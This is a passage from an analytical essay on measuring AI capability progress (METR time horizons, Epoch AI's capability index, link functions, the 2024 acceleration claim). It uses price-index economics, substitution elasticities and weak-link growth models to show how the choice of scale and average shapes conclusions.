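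METR's time horizons depend on which people were timed. If METR had hired people who worked twice as fast on every task, all horizons would halve and the ratio of 61 would stay the same, as it would if minutes were converted to hours. If those people had been twice as fast only on the long tasks, the ratio would shrink. A minute of human work is a good unit only if the same kind of people are timed on both short and long tasks.

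### What Epoch AI claims for the ECI

In its explanation of the index, Epoch AI says that absolute ECI values are "meaningless by themselves" but that comparisons between models are meaningful. Similarly, the slope of a trend line means nothing in isolation, but a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress. Epoch AI also calls the scale linear, so a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, though it adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. In the terms used above, Epoch AI treats the ECI as an interval scale but not a ratio scale.

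Epoch AI's data contain three models almost exactly ten points apart. OTIS Mock AIME is a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and FrontierMath here means its three easier tiers.

| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140.5 | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

The steps from 130 to 140 and from 140 to 150 are nearly equal on the ECI, but the first added 70 percentage points on OTIS Mock AIME and the second added 10. On FrontierMath, the two steps added 10 and 14 points. Someone who looked only at OTIS Mock AIME, the easier benchmark, would say progress had nearly stopped, and someone who looked only at FrontierMath would say it had sped up a little.

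People's impressions are a poor check on the scale's intervals. In a version of their fit that includes earlier models, Ho and colleagues put an early GPT-3 model at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The second jump is more than one and a half times as large as the first, although many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues offer two explanations. OpenAI released many notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the improvement came in smaller steps, and the estimates for early models rest on little data. A third possibility is that the intervals on the scale do not match what anyone means by impressive.

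### How the link function sets the intervals

Lewis (2026) argues for that third possibility in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that claims such as "AI is accelerating" or "AI is hitting a wall" need an interval scale of capability and that no existing measure provides one.

A higher benchmark score usually indicates a better model, but equal rises in score can differ greatly in importance. An autopilot that gives the correct command 90 per cent of the time is useless, and nearly all of its value comes from the last fraction of a per cent. A system that made a scientific breakthrough on 5 per cent of its attempts would already change the world, and raising the rate to 10 per cent would matter less than reaching 5. The curve relating score to ability could have almost any shape, as long as ability rises with score.

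The ECI's link function turns raw scores into distances. With a slope of 1, scores of 27, 50 and 88 per cent place a model's capability 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, level with it and 2 units above it. The rise from 50 to 88 per cent therefore counts as twice the rise from 27 to 50. That ratio comes from the choice of the logistic curve, not from observation. Lewis compares this to IQ tests, whose makers fit the ranking of test-takers to a bell curve. The step from 85 to 100 then equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition.

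Other curves fit the data about as well. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, which had an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve. The two performed similarly in cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit. But the choice of curve matters a great deal near the ends of the scale. Suppose the best model's score rises over two years from 50 to 90 to 99 per cent on one benchmark, and from 20 to 40 to 60 per cent on another. The table shows, for each curve, the second year's gain in capability divided by the first year's. The normal curve is the cumulative bell curve, which is S-shaped like the logistic but approaches its limits faster.

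| Link function | 50% → 90% → 99% | 20% → 40% → 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| Normal curve | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Straight line | 0.23 | 1.00 |

On the first benchmark, progress speeds up slightly, slows down moderately or almost stops, depending on the curve. On the second, where scores stay near the middle of the range, the three curves give much more similar results. An index with many overlapping benchmarks can rely mostly on scores from the middle of each range, which is a good reason to trust it more than any one test.

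In principle, data can show which curve fits better. Chess organisations once assumed in their ratings that performance was normally distributed, but switched to the logistic curve because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmarks provide little such evidence, because the curves differ most near 0 and 100 per cent, where results are noisy and errors in the questions matter most.

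Lewis considers the choice between these curves a fairly minor problem. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple ranks, so most reasonable curves would give similar results. He has stronger doubts about the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve and differ only in how it is shifted and stretched. With equal slopes, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent and a rise from 88 to 95 per cent must each represent about one unit of ability, whether the test consists of chess puzzles, science questions or coding tasks.

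Without this assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models. Each fitted capability C could be replaced with some other increasing function of C, such as its exponential, and every benchmark's curve adjusted to match. The new version would predict the same scores and rank the models in the same order, but space them differently. No set of benchmark results could show which version is right. The only reason to favour the original is that it uses one simple curve for all benchmarks, while the new version needs a different shape for each. The order is also more robust in practice. The section on quality adjustment describes a case in which dropping suspect benchmarks changes the spacing of models but preserves their ranking.

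This matters for growth rates because the benchmarks change along with the models. Designers build new tests to distinguish between the current best models. If ability rose steadily but new benchmarks became more sensitive to small differences, scores would climb faster. The slope α in the ECI's equation is meant to correct for this, and it can as long as all benchmarks share a curve.

Lewis's last objection would remain even if the ECI worked perfectly. If testers assembled benchmarks with identical slopes, each unit of capability would multiply the odds of success on every benchmark by the same factor, so the intervals would have a clear meaning. But the intervals would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and testers still would not know how those odds relate to being good at mathematics or coding.

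This objection also applies to METR's time horizons, which are measured in minutes. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, the advance between these two neighbouring versions would be greater than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Time horizon is a ratio scale of task length, so it is valid to say that GPT-5's horizon is 61 times GPT-4's, but this ratio does not establish how many times more capable GPT-5 is.

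### Long spans and short ones

One reader asked how the link function could be a minor issue if everything also depends on it. Lewis had already distinguished small differences, such as the gap between two versions of Gemini, from the overall shape of the index, which he expects to look much the same under any reasonable curve. In reply, he compared the index to several rulers laid end to end. The marks on each ruler may be badly printed, but a long distance measured with many of them will still be roughly right.

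In the raw scores, the gap between o3 and GPT-5 is 0.14 units, and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05. If the first gap should be twice as large, it is wrong by a factor of two, but correcting it would increase the second by only 13 per cent, to 1.19. A claim that GPT-5 is far above GPT-4 is therefore much safer than a claim that this month's model improved twice as much as last month's.

The comparison with rulers works for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not for units that get steadily longer or shorter along the scale. This drift can create or hide an acceleration. Lewis concedes less here than he seems to, because his main worry is drift.

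The comments under the same essay, whose full title is *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, include other replies. One commenter says that basically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with the essay. Another points out that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, since steady gains on a logistic scale are exponential gains in odds. The formula of Ho and colleagues confirms this, but the equivalence does not settle which of the two, if either, is proportional to capability.

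A defender of the ECI could reply by pointing to temperature. Thermometers based on different physical effects can each seem linear and yet agree only at the two points used to calibrate them, such as 0 and 100 degrees, but physicists still have a settled scale. The defender could say that a scale is justified if it makes other regularities simple. There is some evidence that the ECI does this. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units on average. But each family has only four models, and the estimates for individual families range from about 0.28 to 0.46. Lewis also uses the history of the thermometer, and he thinks AI measurement is at an earlier and more difficult stage of that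 history.

### The acceleration of April 2024

Epoch AI's finding that progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 is a test of how much this matters. Ho and colleagues used a computer program to fit two straight lines to the frontier and find the date at which they meet. That date was April 2024, and the slope was 0.352 raw units a year before it and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95.

If the frontier was at 1.67, the score of Claude 3 Opus, at the break, those slopes put it at 1.32 a year earlier and 2.36 a year later. The table shows the two yearly gains on three scales that rank all these models in the same order: raw capability, the time horizon from the formula given earlier, and the natural logarithm of a model's distance above 0.95 on the raw scale. The value 0.95 was chosen to make the acceleration disappear on the third scale.

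| Scale | Gain before April 2024 | Gain after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of distance above 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Raw capability | 0.35 units | 0.69 units | 2.0 |
| Time horizon | 3.5 min | 57 min | 16 |

An ordinal scale gives no basis for choosing between these rows. The claim that progress doubled in speed relies on the middle row, and so on the logistic curve and its shared shape. The logarithmic scale is contrived, but for it to hold across this period, a raw unit gained before April 2024 would only have to represent about twice as much real ability as one gained afterwards.

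Lewis suggests how something like that could have happened. From 2024 onwards, designers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. He calculates that the slopes of these benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the index has gradually come to measure reasoning more than general ability, models that are good at reasoning will seem to pull ahead faster. He admits this is far from conclusive. Older benchmarks may seem to have shallow slopes simply because recent models score near their ceilings, and steeper slopes do not distort the index if the fit handles them correctly.

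The growth of METR's time horizon sped up at about the same time. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that its doubling time fell from 7 months to 4 in 2024, a ratio of 1.75. This may not be independent support, even though METR uses different tasks and a unit with a true zero. METR's tasks also come from separate collections, one of very short software actions and one of longer projects, and Lewis points out that the curve bends near the point where models move from the first to the second. The reported acceleration is also in the horizon's percentage growth rate, whereas its growth in minutes per year was speeding up all along.

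Apart from the question of scale, the statistical evidence is modest. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average, with a range of 14 to 54 per cent. The ratio in the real data was 1.95, just below their detection threshold of 2.0. Including data from before 2023 lowered it to about 1.7. The break also comes several months before the first reasoning models, which are the usual explanation for it.

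A reader of Lewis's essay proposed testing the acceleration directly by refitting the index with other link functions, using only benchmarks older than the model they score, or letting the slopes differ between older and newer benchmarks. Lewis expects the acceleration to survive the first test and to shrink only a little in the second. He would not count its survival as proof, since a distortion could survive too, but if it vanished under another common link function, that would be strong evidence against it. His assessment seems fair. Progress on the tasks that benchmarks cover probably did get faster in 2024, but "twice as fast" depends on a choice of scale, unlike a doubling of bread output.

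### Averages of normalised scores

Averaging results from several tests raises the same problems. People often normalise the scores first, dividing each by the score of a reference system. Fleming and Wallace (1986) warned against careless use of this method in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, a paper about computer benchmarks.

Suppose machine A runs one program in 1 second and another in 100 seconds, while machine B takes 10 seconds for each. With A as the reference, B's relative times are 10 / 1 = 10 and 10 / 100 = 0.1. Their arithmetic mean is 5.05, so B seems about five times slower than A. With B as the reference, A's relative times are 0.1 and 10, and their mean is also 5.05, so A seems about five times slower than B. A manufacturer could pick whichever reference made its machine look faster.

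The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. For 10 and 0.1 it is 1 whichever machine is the reference, so the two machines score the same. Fleming and Wallace therefore recommended the geometric mean for normalised results. It passes a version of the commensurability test, because dividing all times for one program by the same number changes every machine's mean by the same factor.

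B is still the better machine for someone who needs to run each program once, because it finishes both in 20 seconds and A takes 101. The running times of both programs are in seconds, so they can be added, and the total answers the question. Normalising discards the information that one program takes much longer. The geometric mean suits cases where the units differ and a total would make no sense.

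Comparisons of AI models can also depend on whether successes or failures are counted. Suppose model X solves 10 per cent of the tasks on a coding test and 80 per cent on a mathematics test, while model Y solves 20 and 40 per cent. If the scores are normalised to one model and averaged arithmetically, the other model comes out 25 per cent better, whichever model is the reference. The geometric means of their scores are equal, since 10 × 80 = 20 × 40. But X fails on 90 and 20 per cent of the tasks and Y on 80 and 60, so their geometric mean failure rates are 42 and 69 per cent, and X is clearly better. The geometric mean gives a result that doesn't depend on the reference model, but it is very sensitive to the choice of zero, and both "no successes" and "no failures" are natural zeros for a test score.

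The logistic link has an advantage here because it uses the logarithm of the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Swapping successes and failures only reverses the logarithm's sign, so X leads Y by the same distance either way.

### Which averages suit which scales

Ebert and Welsch (2004) gave a general answer in *Meaningful Environmental Indices*. They asked how one can combine several indicators, such as levels of different pollutants, so that the ranking of two places does not depend on arbitrary choices of unit or zero. Their answer depends on the type of scale and on whether the indicators share it. If they share a scale, any change of unit or zero applies to all of them at once. If they do not, each can change separately. Under some regularity conditions (for instance, that the index never falls when an indicator rises), the permissible indices are these:

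| | Each indicator has its own scale | All indicators share one scale |
|---|---|---|
| Interval scale | Only an index that follows a single indicator | Arithmetic mean, with or without weights |
| Ratio scale | Geometric mean, with or without weights | Any index whose ranking survives multiplying all values by one number |

A small example shows why the top left cell is so empty. Model P has 10 points in coding and 50 in mathematics, and model Q has 20 and 35. The arithmetic mean puts P ahead, 30 to 27.5. Doubling the size of a mathematics point halves the mathematics scores to 25 and 17.5, which puts Q ahead, 18.75 to 17.5. The geometric mean puts Q ahead whatever the size of a point, by 26.5 to 22.4 in the original units. But moving the zero in coding so that both models gain 50 points there puts P ahead, 54.8 to 49.5. Neither mean gives a stable ranking, and by the theorem no other mixture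 of the two domains would either.

Goods belong in the bottom left cell. Loaves and computers each have a true zero and their own unit, so a weighted geometric mean of their growth factors, such as the Törnqvist index, makes sense. Prices can also move goods into the right-hand column by converting them all into dollars.

Domain scores built from separate sets of benchmarks belong, at best, in the top left cell. The ECI avoids that cell because it rests on the assumption that one ability lies behind all the benchmarks, which puts them on a shared interval scale. Weighted sums and comparisons of gaps make sense on that scale, but Ho and colleagues themselves call the assumption false, and it becomes harder to defend as the domains diverge.

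Time horizons are easier to combine into an index than benchmark scores. If testers measured each domain's horizon in minutes of skilled human work, every horizon would have a true zero. An index-maker who believes that an hour of legal work is comparable to an hour of programming could then choose from many averages. One who does not could still use the geometric mean. If coding horizons grew eightfold and legal horizons twofold, their geometric mean with equal weights would grow fourfold, even if coding horizons were measured in minutes and legal horizons in hours. The index-maker would still have to choose the weights, because the theorem restricts only the formula.

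## Substitution between domains and the true index

Time reversal and commensurability are tests of an index's arithmetic. Economists also judge formulas by the economic approach, which assumes that buyers choose what suits them best at the prices they face. The aim is to measure how much better or worse off price changes have made those buyers. In principle this measure has a correct value, so economists can work out how far each formula is from it.

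### The cost of staying equally well off

In 1924 the Russian statistician Alexander Konüs defined what economists now call the true cost-of-living index. It is the least money a household needs to reach a given standard of living at the new prices, divided by the least it needs to reach the same standard at the old prices. The household can change what it buys when prices change.

The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), a report to the US Senate Finance Committee, includes an example in which a household buys a pound each of beef and chicken, both at 1 dollar a pound. Then beef rises to 1.60 dollars and chicken falls to 0.80, and the household buys 0.8 pounds of beef and 2 pounds of chicken. The old basket cost 2 dollars and would now cost 2.40, so the Laspeyres price index is 1.20. The new basket costs 2.88 dollars and would have cost 2.80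 at the old prices, so the Paasche index is 1.03.

The household could buy its old basket for 2.40 dollars and be as well off as before. But it could reach the same satisfaction for less by swapping some beef for chicken, which has become relatively cheap. The true index is therefore below 1.20, and the difference is substitution bias. The later basket would have cost 2.80 dollars at the old prices, but the household could have reached the same satisfaction for less by eating more beef, so the true index is above 1.03.

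Where it lies between the two depends on how readily the household switches. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, written ε here, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two quantities when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. In the example, beef went from the same price as chicken to twice the price, and the household went from equal amounts to 2.5 times as much chicken as beef. If ε is the same at all prices, it must be ln 2.5 / ln 2 = 1.32. The true index is then

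(½ × 1.6^(1−ε) + ½ × 0.8^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) = 1.11

The fixed basket overstates the rise in the cost of living by 9 percentage points. If a household never switches, ε is 0 and the formula gives 1.20, so there is no bias.

### The Boskin Commission

The US consumer price index worked much like the fixed basket in this example, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles it, renewed the basket only about every ten years. Social Security pensions and income tax brackets rise with the index, so even a small overstatement costs the government a great deal. The Senate Finance Committee appointed the Boskin Commission in 1995 to measure the error. The commission estimated that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. It calculated that an error of 1.1 points a year would add 1.07 trillion dollars to the national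 debt by 2008.

| Source of bias | Example | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between groups of goods | Chicken for beef | 0.15 |
| Switching within a group | One variety of apple for another | 0.25 |
| Switching to cheaper shops | Discount stores | 0.10 |
| New products and better quality | Mobile phones, medical care | 0.60 |

Switching of all kinds makes up a little under half of the total, and few critics attacked that part. Gordon (2006), a former member of the commission, reviewed the debate ten years later in *The Boskin Commission Report* and found that most objections concerned quality and new products. Critics said that the commission had guessed too freely by extending results for one product to similar ones, and that it had neglected goods that had got worse. The Bureau complained that the commission gave it too little credit for the many quality adjustments it already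 made. The New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought these adjustments were too large rather than too small. Others thought the commission was too timid because it had put no value on the benefit of wholly new goods.

Another objection came from extending the bias back in time. If the index had overstated inflation by 1.5 points a year since 1569, median income in that year would have been 5.60 dollars at today's prices, enough to buy 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day. Yet the burghers painted by Pieter Brueghel, who died that year, look well fed, and Gordon concluded that the bias must have been zero or negative for part of the past. His later research on clothing and rents supports this. That research led him to lower the part of the commission's 1995–96 figure for quality and new products from 0.61 to 0.43 points, but it does not otherwise count against the figure.

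The commission's estimate of the bias from switching between groups of goods, which nobody disputed, turned out to be too low. Most earlier estimates had been between 0.20 and 0.25 points, but the commission chose 0.15 because the Bureau's newest, still unpublished corrections suggested that figure. The Bureau later began to publish a second index that allows for such switching, and between 2000 and 2006 the ordinary index rose about 0.38 points a year faster than the new one. Gordon therefore raised the estimate of total bias for 1995–96 to between 1.2 and 1.3 points. *Measurement Error in the Consumer Price Index* also found that substitution bias had increased sharply since the mid-1990s, and put the total bias at about 0.9 points after the Bureau's improvements, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 1.4. A more recent estimate by Brent Moulton, a retired government statistician, is about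 0.85, according to Brookings' *Measuring inflation*.

### The Fisher and Törnqvist indices

The commission wanted the Bureau to replace the fixed basket with a formula that allows for switching. One of the two main candidates is the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indices. For the country whose computer output rose from 10 to 40 while the price fell by three quarters, it gives √(1.825 × 1.323) = 1.554, or growth of 55.4 per cent.

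The Törnqvist index is a weighted geometric mean of the growth factors. Each good's weight is the average of its spending shares at the two dates, which is 24.1 per cent for computers and 75.9 per cent for bread. The index is 4^0.241 × 1.1^0.759 = 1.502, which means growth of 50.2 per cent.

Diewert gives a reason for using the Fisher index that does not depend on how buyers behave. The index is the geometric mean of Laspeyres and Paasche and, given one technical condition, is the only symmetric average of the two that passes the time reversal test.

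The economic argument dates from 1976, when Diewert proved that certain formulas exactly measure the change in a buyer's well-being for a flexible family of preferences, meaning one that can match any pattern of substitution near a given point. He called these formulas superlative, a word he took from Irving Fisher, and they include the Fisher and Törnqvist indexes. A statistician can compute them from prices and quantities at the two dates, without estimating the elasticity of substitution.

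The Törnqvist index uses spending shares to measure how much each good matters to a buyer. A buyer who gets the most out of a budget gains equally from the last dollar spent on each good, since otherwise moving a dollar from one to another would leave the buyer better off. So if computers take 25 per cent of spending, 1 per cent more computers raises the buyer's satisfaction by 0.25 per cent, on a scale where 1 per cent more of everything raises it by 1 per cent. Nobody observes how each good's importance changes between the start and end of the period, so the index uses the average of its shares at those two points. A driver can similarly work out the distance covered in a given time from the average of the first and last speeds, and the answer is exact if the acceleration was constant. The index is exact if each good's share changes linearly with the logarithms of the quantities.

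In the beef-and-chicken example both formulas do very well. The true index was 1.110, the Fisher index is 1.111 and the Törnqvist index is 1.110. (The commission printed 1.10 for the Törnqvist index because it took beef's later share of spending as 43 per cent; the purchases imply 44.)

The Fisher and Törnqvist indices do less well on bread and computers, where they differ by five points. If those buyers have a constant elasticity, the data imply that it is 0.93 and that true growth is 50.2 per cent, so the Törnqvist index is right and the Fisher index is too high. With preferences from the other family that Diewert studied, the Fisher index would be right. Superlative indices agree closely when changes are small, but this example has a fourfold rise in one step. AI abilities often change by that much between two measurements, so the choice between two equally respectable formulas could matter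 more for AI than for most consumer goods.

All this depends on buyers optimising at the prices the statistician observes. If a shop rations a good or gives it away, the good's share of spending is a poor guide to how much more of it people would like. A subscriber who pays one monthly fee for an AI model faces no separate price for coding or legal advice. The fee shows that the whole package is worth at least that much to the subscriber, but not which part matters most at the margin.

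### Homotheticity

Even perfect data on rational buyers may not give a single true index. Suppose the price of food doubles, other prices stay the same, and households cannot switch away from food. A poor household that spends 60 per cent of its budget on food needs 60 per cent more money to maintain its standard of living, while a rich household that spends 15 per cent on food needs 15 per cent more. Now suppose that average spending triples over the same period, which turns the typical household from the first kind into the second. With the poor household's standard of living as the reference level, real growth is 88 per cent (3 divided by 1.60). With the rich household's, it is 161 per cent (3 divided by 1.15).

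Paul Samuelson and Subramanian Swamy stated in 1974 that a quantity index is independent of the reference level only if spending shares stay the same when income changes and prices do not. Economists call such preferences homothetic. The Laspeyres and Paasche indices are then upper and lower limits on the same true index, but if preferences are not homothetic, each is a limit on a different one, and the case for averaging them is weaker. The constant-elasticity calculations above assumed homothetic preferences.

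Wolfgang Eichhorn proved in 1978, as Diewert recounts, that no pair of formulas, one using only prices and the other only quantities, can multiply to total spending for every possible combination of prices and quantities. Such a pair does exist if buyers have homothetic preferences, because the formulas then only have to work for the combinations those buyers would choose, which exclude most of the possible ones.

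Real households do not have homothetic preferences, since people spend a smaller share on food as they get richer. Statistical offices can often tolerate this because incomes change slowly from year to year. AI users' preferences are probably further from homothetic. Someone with a weak model may care mostly about fluent text, while someone whose model already writes well may care whether it can finish a week's work unsupervised. If what people value changes with the level of ability in this way, growth measured by the first user's needs differs from growth measured by the second's.

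### Users who switch and developers who switch

Users of AI substitute between domains much as shoppers substitute between goods. A freelancer might spend 20 hours a week writing software and 20 hours drafting contracts, and earn 1,000 dollars from each. An AI model then makes her four times as fast at software and 1.1 times as fast at contracts, and her clients pay the same as before for each finished job. If she keeps splitting her time equally, her income goes from 2,000 to 5,100 dollars, a factor of 2.55. If she can find enough clients to write software all week, it goes to 8,000, a factor of 4. But if every client wants a program and a contract together, she has to spend most of her time on contracts, and her income rises by a factor of 1.73.

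The model is the same in all three cases. An index weighted by fixed hours gives 2.55, which is too low for the freelancer who can switch and too high for the one who has to supply both. The underestimate corresponds to substitution bias in the consumer price index, where the fixed basket makes living standards seem to rise more slowly than they do.

Developers can switch as well, and here the theory is less help. If AI companies put more effort into what benchmarks test, tested abilities will grow faster than untested ones. Suppose software is tested and contracts are not. A composite index would then show a factor of 4, although even the most generous of the usual averages over both domains is only 2.55. It is as if shops cut the prices of the goods in the statisticians' basket and left all other prices alone. (Training on the test questions themselves makes scores unreliable in a further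 way, which the section on quality adjustment covers.)

Economists have a theory of producers who shift towards whatever earns more, and it leads to similar index formulas. In that theory, prices reflect what buyers want, whereas a benchmark's weight is set by the people who do the measuring. A company that responds to that weight may be giving users what they need, if the tests were well chosen, or it may be neglecting something more useful. A Törnqvist index could not distinguish these cases, because its weights would reflect what testers chose, not what anyone values. The resulting error makes progress look too fast, so it has the opposite sign from the one in the consumer price index.

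### What an average assumes

The freelancer's three results come from different assumptions about how well one kind of work can replace the other. Every formula for averaging domains makes an assumption of this kind, whether or not its designer had it in mind. With two domains that grow by factors g₁ and g₂ and contribute equally at the start, a constant elasticity of substitution gives

overall growth factor = (½ × g₁^r + ½ × g₂^r)^(1/r), where r = (ε − 1) / ε

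The table applies this to a case where law grows by a factor of 1.1 and coding by a factor of 4 or 40.

| Elasticity | Equivalent average | Coding × 4 | Coding × 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | Arithmetic mean | 2.55 | 20.55 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 2.10 | 6.63 |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 1.73 | 2.14 |
| 0.3 | None in common use | 1.45 | 1.48 |
| 0 (strict complements) | The smaller factor | 1.10 | 1.10 |

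The second column of results matters more than the first. If the domains are perfect substitutes, another tenfold improvement in coding raises the total about eightfold. If the elasticity is 0.3, it raises the total by only 2 per cent, because weak capability in law already limits nearly everything that better coding could contribute. Two people who agree about every benchmark result could therefore disagree about whether AI had made huge progress or hardly any, if they assume different elasticities.

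The formula holds the effort in each domain fixed. Someone who can move effort between domains does better, which is why the freelancer with paired jobs got 1.73 rather than 1.10. Her clients treated the two products as strict complements, but she could use the hours she saved on software to draft more contracts.

Artificial Analysis takes an arithmetic mean of its categories, so a one-point gain in coding fully offsets a one-point loss in science. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, but it would score 23.7 with a geometric mean of the four categories and 21.5 with a harmonic mean. A model with equal scores in all four categories would have the same total under all three means, so the choice of mean could change the order of two models with similar totals.

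In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) proposes an index that takes a weighted geometric mean of ten properties, such as planning, memory and control of a physical body, to penalise lopsided systems. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9 on nine properties and 0.1 on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 0.82 but a geometric mean of 0.72. If the tenth score is 0, the geometric mean is 0, whatever the other scores are. That is a strong claim to make about, say, a model that is brilliant at mathematics but has no body. The result also depends on where zero is set. Chojecki generally sets it at the level of a strong existing system, so a model could be quite capable on a property and still score 0.

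The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the commission had the same argument about consumer goods. The commission recommended using geometric means to combine prices within a group, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. The Bureau replied that shoppers may take a blue shirt instead of a white one, but patients often cannot replace one medicine with another. Gordon answered that medicines made up only 1.2 per cent of the index and that most groups probably had an elasticity above 1. In 1999 the Bureau adopted geometric means for categories covering about 61 per cent of consumer spending, which lowered measured inflation by about 0.2 percentage points a year. A capability index could similarly use different averages for different groups of domains, though its makers would have much less evidence about which domains can substitute for each other.

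### Weak links

The best evidence on elasticities comes from economic research on automation, which looks at substitution between tasks across a whole economy rather than between AI domains. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks weak links when the elasticity between them is below 1. The scarcest tasks then limit production, even with unlimited amounts of the others. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3.

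Jones and Tonetti support this figure with estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. One survey of the literature argues for a mean of 0.3, and two recent studies found 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. Firms can respond to wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute than the tasks themselves, so Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits. Those limits are better evidence against a high elasticity between tasks than for 0.3 specifically.

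The other evidence comes from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but the share of US private business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would be large by now. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect with an elasticity of substitution below 1.

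To show how strong the effect can be, Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does all software work, about 2 per cent of the economy, in unlimited amounts. Output is then multiplied by (1 / (1 − s))^(ε/(1−ε)), where s is the share of the economy that becomes unlimited and ε is the elasticity of substitution. Output rises by 2 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5 and by 0.9 per cent with 0.3. If AI instead does all human mental work, which they put at a third of the economy, output rises by only about 19 per cent with an elasticity of 0.3. It rises by 50 per cent with 0.5 and more than triples with 0.75.

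These calculations hold the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the people whose work AI had taken over stopped working. Like the freelancer, they could do something else. Suppose they moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there. That would double the labour in those jobs, which account for another third of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.3, the same kind of formula then gives a gain of about 48 per cent instead of 19. Retraining half the workforce would be slow and incomplete, but 19 per cent is too low for anything beyond the short run.

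In Jones and Tonetti's full model, workers can move, and automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to just 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth reaches 9.6 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If 5 per cent of tasks always needed people, unlimited output of the other 95 per cent would raise production 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, and growth would then fall back to the rate at which people improve at the remaining work. Benjamin Jones (not Tonetti's co-author, Charles Jones) suggested in 2025 that bottlenecks could also limit how much automating research and development raises growth.

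The historical part of the model relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks American industries had automated in each period. The model's designers admit that this is a weak point and call it a "heroic measurement". From these estimates, they infer that machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that lower limit drops to 0.1 points.

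Critics mostly think that the weak links will disappear sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. It cites an earlier version of the model in which output was only 4 per cent higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects automation to come earlier than Charles Jones assumes, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in the fastest scenario of the version it discusses. This view is compatible with a low elasticity, because if machines do every task by 2040, human work no longer limits growth.

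The figure of 0.3 is at most suggestive for an index of AI capability, because it describes tasks in the whole economy and domains of AI ability may combine differently. A program to run a hospital's records needs both good code and a sound grasp of medical law, so weakness in one reduces the value of the other. By contrast, a user who gets a better travel plan benefits regardless of how good the model's chess lessons are. People can also step in where the model is weak. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a person can always do a task that no machine does well, so the weakest task is still done as well as that person can do it. An average close to the minimum therefore suits AI systems that work alone on projects spanning several domains better than it suits AI as most people use it.

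It would also be the wrong average for measuring danger. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can break the whole chain. An AI model that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An index meant to warn of such attacks should track the fastest-growing domain, which grew by a factor of 4 in the example, even though the other domain grew by a factor of only 1.1.

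## Chained indices and the replacement of benchmarks

The formulas discussed so far compare two dates. A series that runs for decades must connect many, and the simplest way is to keep one set of weights throughout. But those weights become outdated as prices and habits change, and the basket comes to include goods no longer sold and omit new ones. Diewert traces the remedy to Julius Lehr in 1885 and Alfred Marshall in 1887, who proposed comparing each year only with the one before, using goods sold in both, and multiplying the results. If output grows by 3 per cent in one year and 4 per cent in the next, the chain index is 1.03 × 1.04 = 1.071. Each link can be a Laspeyres, Paasche or Fisher index, and its weights are never more than a year old.

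### The change to US GDP in 1996

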